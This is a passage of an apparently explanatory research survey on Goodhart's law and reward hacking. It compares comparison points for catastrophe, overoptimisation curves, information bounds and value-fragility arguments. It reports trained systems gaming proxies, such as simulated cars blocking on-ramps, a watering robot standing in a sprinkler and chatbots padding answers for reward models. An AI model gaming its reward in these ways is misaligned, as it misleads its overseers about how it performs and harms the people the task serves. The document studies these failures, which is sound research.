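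Their upper anchor is baseline value, so they count any performance below what people would have had without the agent as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below it too, so a definition of catastrophe also needs a lower anchor. They call this orthogonal value: the expected true reward of a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of what people want and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

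V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

The largest η that satisfies this is the degree of catastrophe. At 0, people are no worse off than without the agent, and at 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the actual world better than an arbitrary one. The definition caps the degree at 1, so a malicious agent that does worse than orthogonal value gets the same score as one that reaches it.

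These values are averages over the designer's uncertainty. She may not know how the environment works. Even if she does, and could write down exactly what she wants given enough time, she does not yet know which program would express it. Marklund and colleagues average over both kinds of uncertainty, so they assess a method of designing agents rather than a single agent or incident. A method that leaves things at baseline value nine times out of ten and at orthogonal value the tenth time has a degree of 0.1. So does a method that always loses a tenth of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value. Telling a rare disaster from a steady small loss requires looking at the distribution as well.

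Baseline value is normally higher than orthogonal value because people have already improved the world, they continue to improve it, and evolution has adapted them to it. For example, humans want oxygen and live on a planet that has it. Marklund and colleagues calculate both values in a small example, a 48 by 48 grid whose edges wrap around. The reward is highest near one randomly placed cell and lowest near another. The starting cell tends to be close to the high-reward cell, because people have been active there. Without an agent, the state stays where it is with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves one step closer to the high-reward cell. A reward t steps ahead counts for 0.9^t as much as an immediate one.

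Orthogonal value is exactly 0 in this grid, because a cell chosen without regard to what people want is as likely to be near the bad cell as near the good one. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from staying in the starting cell forever and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on making.

An agent that froze the grid in its starting state would destroy nothing, so its loss against the start would be zero. But its degree of catastrophe would be 3.7/7.8, or 0.47, because it would prevent all further improvement. If the designer hardly discounts the future, the degree rises to about 0.57, because people would otherwise have spent nearly all of that future at the good cell. Marklund and colleagues use the grid to show how to calculate the anchors. Their claim that a drop to orthogonal value is terrible is about a richer world, not this simple grid.

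### The argument from Minecraft

Minecraft is a computer game in which players build structures from blocks. In the example, a designer has spent a long time building a city and then considers using an AI agent to help. The world is a thousand cells long, wide and high, a billion cells in all, and each cell can hold any of 440 types of block.

A program for the uniform distribution, under which every arrangement of blocks is equally likely, needs only one short formula. Marklund and colleagues count 12 symbols, ignoring the parts that every program shares. An arrangement drawn at random from this distribution almost certainly contains no buildings or parks, so it is a catastrophe compared with the city. It also almost certainly avoids what the designer detests. In their example, the designer has a phobia of spiders, and the worst possible city is one whose buildings all look like giant spiders.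 Another simple distribution puts all its probability on a world filled with air, which also contains no city and no giant spiders.

The remaining step is to rule out a simple distribution that happens to favour good cities. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that a program for such a distribution would have to describe features people want, and that 12 symbols are too few to do so. The same reasoning rules out spider cities. They conclude that the simplest distribution, whichever it is, has a value far below the city's and far above the worst case.

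Orthogonal value is a better lower anchor than the worst case when the worst case is extreme. Suppose the ideal city is worth 1, the present city 0.6, an empty world 0 and the spider city −9. The normalised regret is 4 per cent for the present city and 10 per cent for the empty world, so wiping out the whole city adds only six percentage points. On the scale from baseline to orthogonal value, if the city would otherwise have stayed as it is, wiping it out moves the degree from 0 to 1. An agent that acts at random would also be a poor anchor. In Minecraft it would hardly affect the city, so its value would be just below the baseline, but in a more fragile environment random actions might ruin everything.

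But the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could construct a language in which a single symbol stands for the designer's ideal city. The simplest distribution could then put all its probability on that city, so orthogonal value would be the highest value possible and the definition would be useless. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect every commonly used language to give the same verdict in Minecraft. They also prove that, in any language, a simple distribution can't concentrate on states that are complex in that language. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because a state that is complex in one language may be simple in another. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple states in ordinary languages are seldom desirable.

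When good states are not complex, as in the recommender example, the size of a loss on this scale can depend heavily on which simple distribution is used. Suppose the old ranking would have gone on producing 16 a month and the proxy's outcome produces 14.14, a loss of 1.86. One simple distribution puts all its probability on the state in which every attribute is zero, which is worth 0. Another draws at random from all the feasible states without negative attributes, whose average value is 13.58. The loss is 12 per cent of the distance from 16 to 0, but 77 per cent of the distance from 16 to 13.58.

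| Upper anchor | Lower anchor | Loss as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum, 20 | Worst state, 0 | 29% |
| Optimum, 20 | Worst state, −20 | 15% |
| Optimum, 20 | Worst state, −80 | 6% |
| Old ranking, 16 | Every attribute zero, 0 | 12% |
| Old ranking, 16 | Random feasible state, 13.58 | 77% |

If the platform had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), worth 12, the random state would have been better than the baseline. The definition is meaningless in that case, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. Their scale suits environments in which valuable states are rare and people have already found some of them. This may well describe the real world, but not most of the toy models in which researchers prove theorems about proxies. Readers who see a degree of catastrophe reported for such a model should check which two anchors were used and try at least one other lower anchor. The same applies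 to claims about the far future that place human extinction at 0 and the best possible future at 1.

The lower anchor also doesn't have to be a state that anyone could bring about. Under the uniform distribution, the entire Minecraft world would change at random at every step, which no player could make happen. The calculation still works, but a degree of 1 may then be more than any real agent could cause.

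### The information that a safe objective must carry

The definition replaces one that the same three researchers used in an early version of their March 2026 paper, the one with the coding agent for the energy grid. That paper uses contemporary value and, below it, primordial value, which results when a capable agent optimises a reward function that contains no information about what people want. The researchers gave up this kind of anchor because its validity depends on what such an agent would achieve. Whether a capable agent with an unrelated goal causes a catastrophe is the question under dispute, and putting this agent at the bottom of the scale assumes part of the answer.

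The March paper's main theorem concerns how much a proxy must reveal about the true reward. It measures this by mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the proxy provides about the true reward. The designer picks a safety threshold T between primordial and contemporary value and wants a system that maximises the proxy to achieve at least T on average. Let L be primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome, where attainability is the probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over possible environments. Rewards are at most 1, and each outcome's true reward is independent of every other outcome's. The proxy must then carry at least

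(1/a) × [T log₂(T/L) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − L))]

bits about the true reward.

The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and any given environment makes just one group attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy rates highest. For the agent to do well on average, the top-rated outcome has to be good in most of the groups. Since the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the next. The designer therefore has to provide the information needed to identify a good outcome, which is the expression in square brackets, a million times over.

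With L at 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the threshold largely determines the result.

| Safety threshold T | Bits per group | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.51 | 5.5 million bits |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.2 million bits |
| 0.02 | 0.0056 | 5,600 bits |

If contemporary value is 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 counts any drop below that value as a catastrophe. A threshold of 0.1 lets the agent destroy four fifths of what an uninformed policy would have produced, and the required information falls to about a tenth. As T approaches L, the requirement disappears. So the claim that a safe objective needs an enormous amount of information depends on the threshold, and people who disagree about it may disagree only about how bad an outcome must be to count as unsafe.

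The lower reference value matters much less. Cutting L from 0.01 to 10⁻¹² raises the minimum at T = 0.5 from 2.3 million bits to 19 million. The first figure is about 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. The prohibitive figures in the March paper come from its description of the coding agent, in which an outcome is the entire record of future prompts, data and test logs. The researchers suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of them.

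The bound also depends on where the reward scale puts zero, although that choice makes no difference to anyone's preferences. The affine change from r to (r + 1)/2 keeps every reward at or below 1, but it raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 and L to 0.505, and the formula then gives 0.18 million bits instead of 2.3 million. Both numbers are correct lower bounds for the same problem, so the larger one applies. The formula is strongest when outcomes chosen without regard to human preferences score close to zero, and comparing two such bounds requires checking that their zeros match.

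The most important assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, and human preferences plainly violate it. Someone who learns that one blackout is terrible also learns a good deal about how bad other blackouts are. The researchers recognise this limitation and prove an extension that divides outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now refers to the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell instead of one particular outcome.

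They then argue that this hardly helps. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are about equally attainable, an environment that rules out one outcome in a cell also rules out the others, so the whole cell is no more attainable than a single outcome. This is reasonable for narrow cells but doubtful for broad ones. For example, a capable agent could probably reach some outcome in the cell "the grid keeps running and nobody has tampered with its safety systems" in nearly every environment, even though any one detailed record of events is almost impossible to reproduce. If a is 0.9, the minimum at T = 0.5 is 2.6 bits.

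A defender of the bound can answer that such a description also covers outcomes people would hate, such as the agent keeping the grid running by cutting off every hospital. Its outcomes then differ in true reward, so the description is not a cell in the theorem's sense. The designer has to add conditions, and each one narrows the cell and may make it harder to reach. At an attainability of one in a thousand, the minimum is about 2,300 bits. Whether the real requirement is closer to a few bits or to billions depends on how broad the regions of uniformly acceptable outcomes are and how reliably an agent could reach them. The March paper has no estimate of either beyond its guess of "millions or billions".

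## Reading the comparison point in experiments with trained models

Experiments with trained models usually report true performance as a curve that rises early in training and later falls. Researchers describe the fall as "overoptimisation", "reward hacking" or "catastrophic", but they have used each term with more than one comparison point. Suppose a language model scores 0 before training on a proxy, climbs to 1 and ends at 0.4, while training on the true objective would have taken it to 2. It ends 0.6 below its peak, 0.4 above its start and 1.6 below the best known result. One researcher can therefore report overoptimisation while another denies reward hacking, and both can be right by their own definitions.

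The first thing to check is usually what zero on the vertical axis represents. It also matters whether anyone trained a model on the true objective, because without that run readers can't estimate the best attainable result from the curve.

### A peak, with the starting model at zero

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the design for these measurements. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

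They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's distribution over answers has moved from the initial model's. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy averages 0, so a positive R is a gain over that policy. They use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising past the point where the gold score begins to fall, so a model can be overoptimised and still be much better than it was before training.

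The formulas also give the distance at which the gain disappears. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. KL divergence is d squared, so the score returns to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

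For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold score peaks at n = 100, where the divergence is 3.6, it falls below its starting value at a divergence of 14.5, which takes about 5.2 million answers per question. The largest run used 60,000 answers per question, so it could reach that point only if the peak came at n = 32 or earlier.

These crossing points are extrapolated from fitted formulas. The best-of-n formula has some support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d. Both formulas also fall without limit as d grows, and Gao and colleagues write of an "unbounded loss of utility" in the limit. But both must be wrong for large enough d, because a model with a maximum answer length can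 give only finitely many answers, and its average gold score can't fall below the score of the worst one. The researchers also advise caution because more capable models might actively manipulate the proxy.

Gao and colleagues did not train a policy directly on the gold model in this experiment, so the peak is only the best point on one path. They use "shortfall" differently, for the gap between a policy's proxy score and its gold score. That gap measures how much the proxy overstates the gold score, and it can be large even for a policy close to the optimum.

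The gold model is itself a proxy, as one riddle from the paper's appendix shows. The riddle is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Curves averaged over many questions are smoother, but they still rely on the gold model's scores.

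### Below the base policy

*Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward falls below the base policy's, which is a stricter threshold than falling below the peak true reward. It also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, which rules out objectives that were never reasonable stand-ins. By this definition, Gao and colleagues' models are not reward hacking between the peak and the point where their true reward falls below the base policy's.

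The researchers tested the definition in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions, and in a diabetes simulator, it prioritizes saving money on insulin. The fourth setting is a chatbot trained on a small reward model, with a larger one serving as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.

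| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Loss against the base policy | Loss as a share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 55.10 | 98% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 17.31 | 64% |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 526.4 | 95% |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | no run | 7.21 | unknown |
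| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 3.51 | 57% |

The scores are medians over five training runs. Each setting has its own units, so the losses can't be compared between rows, but the shares in the last column can, because they are ratios of differences. In traffic, nearly all of the shortfall is damage relative to the base policy. With the tomatoes, 43 per cent of the shortfall is improvement that the robot never made.

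The last column treats training on the true reward as the optimum, which is only approximately right. In the tomato setting, a policy trained on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the base policy's behaviour scored 9.17, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54. The chatbot has no run trained on the true reward because the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model too.

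A claim to have prevented reward hacking leaves open how much the policy improved. With the best version of the penalty, the traffic policy scored −1.15 and the pandemic policy −10.24. Both are better than the base policy, so neither is reward hacking, but the traffic policy achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced, and the pandemic policy only 21 per cent. These results are also for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they could see the true reward, as a developer usually can't.

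The paper's theorem makes the same comparison. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. With each gain over the base policy in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.125. The optimum doesn't appear in the formula, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee and still have large regret.

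### A drop from the peak, on a scale from worst to best

*Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures the fall from the peak on a normalised scale, with the worst policy at 0 and the best at 1. Its "normalised drop height" is the difference between the highest true reward along the optimisation path and the true reward at the end. (The printed definition subtracts in the opposite order, so a drop comes out negative, although the text counts positive values as drops.)

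The researchers generated small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and drew pairs of random reward functions. They treated one function as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. This percentage doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because it depends on the mixture of environments and proxies, and some proxies are nearly identical to the true reward while others are almost unrelated to it.

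Drop height also measures only declines in true reward. If true reward climbs steadily to 0.5 and stays there, the drop height is 0, but the policy ends half the range below the optimum. A policy that falls from 0.9 to 0.8 has the same drop height as one that falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but their regrets are 0.2 and 0.8.

The height of the drop also does not measure a loss against the status quo. The paths in these experiments start with almost no optimisation, where the policy acts nearly at random. Hardly any operator uses a random policy before deployment, so even a policy that ends below where it started has not necessarily left anyone worse off than an existing system would.

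### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses "catastrophic" for a case in which a policy reaches an arbitrarily high proxy reward but its true utility is no higher than the base model's, because all the optimisation has gone into error in the proxy. If people would otherwise have used the base model, they lose nothing compared with the start, and the degree of catastrophe by Marklund and colleagues' definition is also zero.

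The result depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Developers often penalise a model in proportion to its KL divergence from its base model, hoping that this limits the damage from a faulty reward. Suppose the base model's answers have a heavy-tailed distribution of proxy rewards, with probability 1/t² of a reward above t. A new policy could copy the base model 99% of the time and otherwise draw only from the base model's answers with rewards above 1,000. Those answers have an average reward of 2,000, so the policy's average proxy reward rises by about 20, for a KL divergence of about 0.08. If the policy instead copies the base model except for one time in 100,000, when it draws from answers with rewards above a million, the average rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00015. True utility hardly changes, because almost every answer is the same as before.

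With a light tail, where the probability falls as exp(−t), both policies have a divergence of about 10, so the penalty is effective. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility is unbounded, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the distributions were consistent with light tails, and one, for the larger model on random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best example 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. (The paper prints 0.026, but its inputs give 0.019.) The test concerns the reward's tail, which is only indirect evidence about the error. The theorem shows that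 bad policies exist within a small divergence, but not that training would find them.

Other results on heavy tails allow true utility to fall much further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the goal plus an error and select the options with the highest measure. They call Goodhart's law "strong" when the goal and the measure become negatively correlated among the selected options. In one of their strong cases, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal. As selection gets stricter, the average goal among the selected options rises from 0.5, then falls sharply and returns to 0.5. The drop from the peak is large, but the average ends no lower than it would be under unoptimised choice.

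In their worst case, the goal is never above zero, and its average falls from −1 before selection to minus infinity. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse, so choosing the highest measure means choosing the worst outcomes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, redefine "strong" to mean that the goal falls to its minimum, so the case that returns to 0.5 is only weak. In their own strong example, the goal is never negative and averages 1 before selection. Heavier optimisation drives this average to 0, so the loss against the start never exceeds 1. The shortfall from the optimum has no limit, because the goal has no upper bound.

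These differences matter for *Take Goodhart Seriously*, which argues that under strong optimisation, true utility plausibly falls by default as the proxy rises, and can even fall without bound. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal make a fall plausible, but only back to the starting level. For utility to fall without bound, the proxy's most extreme overestimates must occur at the worst outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that an omitted attribute could produce that pattern, but measurements of reward models provide no evidence that it is usual.

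El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how strongly users become attached to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measured and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best measured score has a true score of 986, which is 55,553 below the best true score of 56,539. The simulation has no algorithm already in use, so the loss against the status quo can't be calculated.

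### What the latest measurements compare

Recent writing uses "reward hacking" more broadly than the base-policy definition. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models that maximise the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective, and notes that the failure rarely looks like total collapse. A chatbot that pads its answers to please a reward model could count, even if its answers are better than before training. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy reward for the same answer. A large gap shows that the proxy is wrong about that answer, but not whether people are worse off.

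Work on the curves themselves mostly measures reward relative to the base policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies a policy that maximises a learned proxy within a fixed KL budget K. Following Gao and colleagues, it takes the gold reward to grow like √K at first and to decline beyond some budget K*. It then examines how the budget should depend on the number of human comparisons used to learn the proxy, and the resulting gain over the base policy.

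*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supplies the upper reference point that those curves lack. It shows that, under a KL penalty with weight λ, the largest possible gain over the base model is λ times the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Suppose a base model gives two answers equally often, one worth 1 and the other 0. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the good answer 73 per cent of the time, a gain of 0.23. If a proxy-trained model stays within the same KL divergence and gives the good answer 60 per cent of the time, it scores 0.1 above the base model, 0.13 below the best policy within that divergence and 0.4 below a policy that always gives the good answer. Anyone reporting a shortfall therefore needs to state the KL budget. The paper also bounds the gap between proxy and gold rewards, but only for proxies that are right on average,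 and it leaves systematic bias to later work.

Curves on a shared scale can't always be read this way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores for several sizes of policy and reward model on a common vertical scale. According to its captions, the horizontal values are not raw KL measurements (some are negative, which a KL divergence cannot be), and the plot is not a fitted scaling law. Readers can compare the heights of the curves, but they can't apply the factor of 2 or 2.7 to the distances.

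### When an imperfect reward helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against 13 reward models, using another reward model as the truth. They measured the increase in true reward over the initial policy and correlated it with the reward models' ranking accuracy, their ability to put the better answer first. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they stopped counting some of the ranking errors that their theory classes as harmless.

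They report a "regret" measured against the best of the 13 resulting increases in true reward. If the best reward model raises true reward by 0.4 and the chosen one by 0.3, the regret is 25 per cent. If the chosen one lowers it by 0.1, the regret is 125 per cent. A regret of zero means only that no other reward model in the set would have done better.

Their claim that errors can be beneficial uses yet another comparison, with a model trained on the true reward. During training, the score that sets an answer's probability rises in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and all the rest are worth −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the mediocre answer's score initially rises 89 times as fast as the best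 one's. The model concentrates on the mediocre answer and takes a long time to move away from it. If a proxy wrongly rates the mediocre answer at −1, the model doesn't concentrate on it, and training reaches the best answer sooner.

Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with exact training signals, that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. In an experiment with a language model, each answer had to satisfy two constraints. When one was much easier, partial credit for a single constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward for satisfying both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

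The benefit is therefore faster training than with the true reward, and other errors in the same proxy may still do harm. This speedup also explains why a finite run on the true reward is an unreliable estimate of the optimum, as in the tomato setting. Anyone who uses such a run as the upper reference point should treat it as an achieved level that a better training method, or even a flawed reward, may exceed.

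### What an experiment should report

- The true score of the base policy, and of whatever people would use if nobody deployed the new system, in the same units as the final score.
- The true score at the peak and at the end of training, with the amount of optimisation at each, and which points come from a fitted curve instead of a measurement.
- The best true score that anyone obtained under the same budget, including runs on the true objective, or a statement that no such run exists.
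- What the zero and the unit of the scale represent, and whether they are the same for every model in a plot.
- Who or what judged true performance, and whether the judge could itself be exploited.
- The spread across questions and training runs, since an average gain can include many answers that are worse than the base policy's.

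## Checking the claim that small errors in values destroy most value

Many people who worry about advanced AI believe that human values are fragile, meaning that if a powerful system optimises for something slightly different from what people want, the future will lose most of its value. The claim is about whole futures, so nobody can test it by experiment, and there is no base policy to compare against. A reader can still ask what the outcome is being compared with, what sets the scale, how large the error is and how hard the system optimises. Before answering these questions, it helps to know which kinds of loss imply which others.

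### Which losses imply which

The shortfall from the optimum is always at least as large as the loss against the start, so if the losses against the start are unbounded across a family of problems, the shortfalls are too.

A large shortfall from the optimum does not imply a loss relative to the start. In the growing-budget calculation, the shortfall and the gain over the start both grew without limit. The loss is the shortfall minus the improvement available at the start, U(s*) − U(s₀), so this can happen only if that improvement also grows without limit. In the exponential example, a start at (−1, −1) is 3.44 below the optimum wherever the floor lies, so a shortfall of 22,024 means a loss of 22,021. If the start is the optimum, the two measures are equal.

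If more of the numeraire always makes people better off, they need compensation exactly when they are worse off than at the start. But even a tiny loss can be impossible to compensate, as in the two-good example, while a modest transfer can make up for an enormous loss. At (10, −10) in the exponential example, no amount of x restores the utility of the start at (0, 0), but 9.3 units of y from outside would.

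| What someone has shown | Loss against the start | Shortfall from the optimum | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss against the start exceeds M | more than M | more than M | some, perhaps little |
| The shortfall exceeds M | perhaps none, or a gain | more than M | perhaps none |
| The shortfall exceeds M, and the start is within g of the optimum | more than M − g | more than M | some, if M is at least g |
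| No amount of the numeraire is enough | some, perhaps tiny | at least as large as the loss | no amount is enough |

People who claim that values are fragile usually mean that the outcome has only a small fraction of the value of the best possible future. Let v be that fraction, and let b be the fraction that people would have had without the system. The system has made things worse exactly when v is below b, so concluding from a small v that people will be worse off also requires a view about b.

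### What "small" can mean

If a proxy is never wrong by more than e, the shortfall from optimizing it is at most 2e. On a scale from 0 for a worthless outcome to 1 for the best, losing most of the value therefore requires an error above 0.25 somewhere. An error that is small in units of utility can't destroy most of the value. Anyone who claims that small errors can must be measuring error differently, perhaps by the length of the description, the number of things missing from it, or how often it gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases.

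The research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives an extreme case in which putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values, a change of about one bit, makes the system seek the worst possible outcome. Measured in utility, though, this error is as large as possible. If U runs from 0 to 1, the reversed function 1 − U is wrong by 1 at both the best and worst outcomes.

According to the same note, small changes usually have small effects. Suppose true utility at a distance d from the optimum is 1 − kd²/2, and the proxy peaks at that distance. Optimizing the proxy then loses kd²/2, so halving the error d cuts the loss to a quarter. The constant k measures how strongly people care about the error. An error of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01 if k is 2 and 0.5 if k is 100. People may care strongly about errors in a few directions and hardly at all about errors in the rest. A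 small error then causes a large loss only if it lies in one of those few directions and the constraints let the system move that way.

Leaving an attribute out of the proxy also differs from giving it too little weight. Suppose the recommender, with its budget of 100 and no attribute below zero, now has a proxy that includes all four attributes but gives well-being a weight of *a* instead of the correct weight of 1. In the first case, true utility is the sum of the attributes, and the proxy is revenue + engagement + diversity + *a* × well-being. In the second, true utility is the product of the attributes, so a community with no well-being has zero utility, and the proxy raises well-being to the power *a*.

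| Weight on well-being | Share of the optimum, if utility is a sum | Share of the optimum, if utility is a product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 18% |
| 0 | 87% | 0% |

When true utility is a product, omitting well-being destroys all value, while giving it half the right weight loses 8 per cent. The comparison point still matters, as the row for 0.01 shows. True utility in that row is 110, which is 82 per cent below the optimum of 625. But the old ranking at (1, 1, 7, 7) has a utility of only 49, so the flawed system more than doubles the status quo.

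### Yudkowsky's claim and its restatements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of the claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Unless a goal system that reliably inherits human morality in detail shapes the future, he writes, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feeling of having made a discovery or found the perfect lover, but doesn't care whether it has. A third has every human value except concern for conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this last mind is possible.)

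Each of these minds lacks a whole dimension of value, so each belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the weight is zero. Yudkowsky also writes that some single blows would shatter all value, but not every one would. So the essay supports only the claim that some errors that look small are fatal, though people often repeat it as "any small error is fatal".

Yudkowsky later restated the claim more strongly, in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*. If one begins to mutate a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness, Yudkowsky writes, the value that the resulting AI creates "falls off rapidly". This is a claim about typical mutations, with the size of the error measured in bytes, and the three minds from 2009 can't establish it. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, objected that those minds are very specific sorts of "slightly different".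 *Formalizing the fragility of values* takes a position in between. It states the belief that, of the approximations of human values that might end up in an AI system, a non-trivial fraction would lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial fraction to a good outcome, and the expectation that mathematical work could sharpen this belief.

Yudkowsky's essay gives no unit for value and only implies a zero, a universe without anything worth having. It assumes the strongest possible optimiser, since each mind controls everything it could ever reach. The loss it describes is the worth of the future, and it never compares the outcome with the present.

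Whether people would also be worse off than today depends on the example. Yudkowsky's example of a future without human values is a universe full of paperclips, in which nobody is alive. Anyone who values people at all will rank that below the present, whatever numbers they assign, and no additional paperclips would make up for it. The mind without boredom is a harder case, because someone who thinks that only the quality of experience matters could rank an eternity of one superb experience far above the world of 2009. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including friends of his, hold views of this kind. For them, omitting boredom does not change the optimum.

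### The argument from extreme optimisation

Carlsmith knows of only one argument that comes close to a formal case for fragility, an extreme version of Goodhart's law. It runs in four steps:

1. Within a limited range of options, the true utility and a slightly wrong one are correlated.
2. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger range.
3. In that larger range the correlation breaks down, so a very high score on the wrong utility is no evidence about the true one.
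4. The expected true utility of the outcome is therefore that of a random point in the larger range.

He adds that this is bad news only if a random point disappoints you, as a random arrangement of matter and energy disappoints Yudkowsky. The comparison point is therefore an average over possibilities, similar to the orthogonal value that Marklund and colleagues use, and the premise that such an average is worth little is explicit.

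The conclusion depends mostly on that premise. In the previous section's results on independent errors, extreme selection also returned true value to the average of the available options. For a language model, that average is the base model's, so people end up about as well off as before. For a superintelligence, the options are all the arrangements of matter it can bring about, and the average arrangement contains no people, so the same argument predicts extinction. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to say how far the system's options extend beyond what people already do.

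Step 3 needs more support too. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as airtight, and writes that one would have to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument also applies to differences between people, because it puts no lower limit on how much the two utilities must differ. Classical utilitarians might, on reflection, split into groups with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. If the argument holds, each group's ideal universe would be close to worthless to the others. By the same reasoning, you couldn't trust yourself after reading a book that changed your values a little. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create something much better than paperclips if they controlled the future.

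One can escape this conclusion by arguing that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another possibility is that limited resources can satisfy selfish or partial desires, so people with enormous resources would spend most of them on aims they share. He asks why, if this answers the argument for humans, developers couldn't give an AI desires that can be satisfied in the same way. He also notes that people have never faced this problem with one another, since no person has ever become dictator of the reachable universe and rearranged all of it. If differences between humans turn out not to be fatal under heavy optimisation, that is some evidence that small differences between people and AI systems may not be either.

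### "Worse off" and "arbitrarily low" in the same paper

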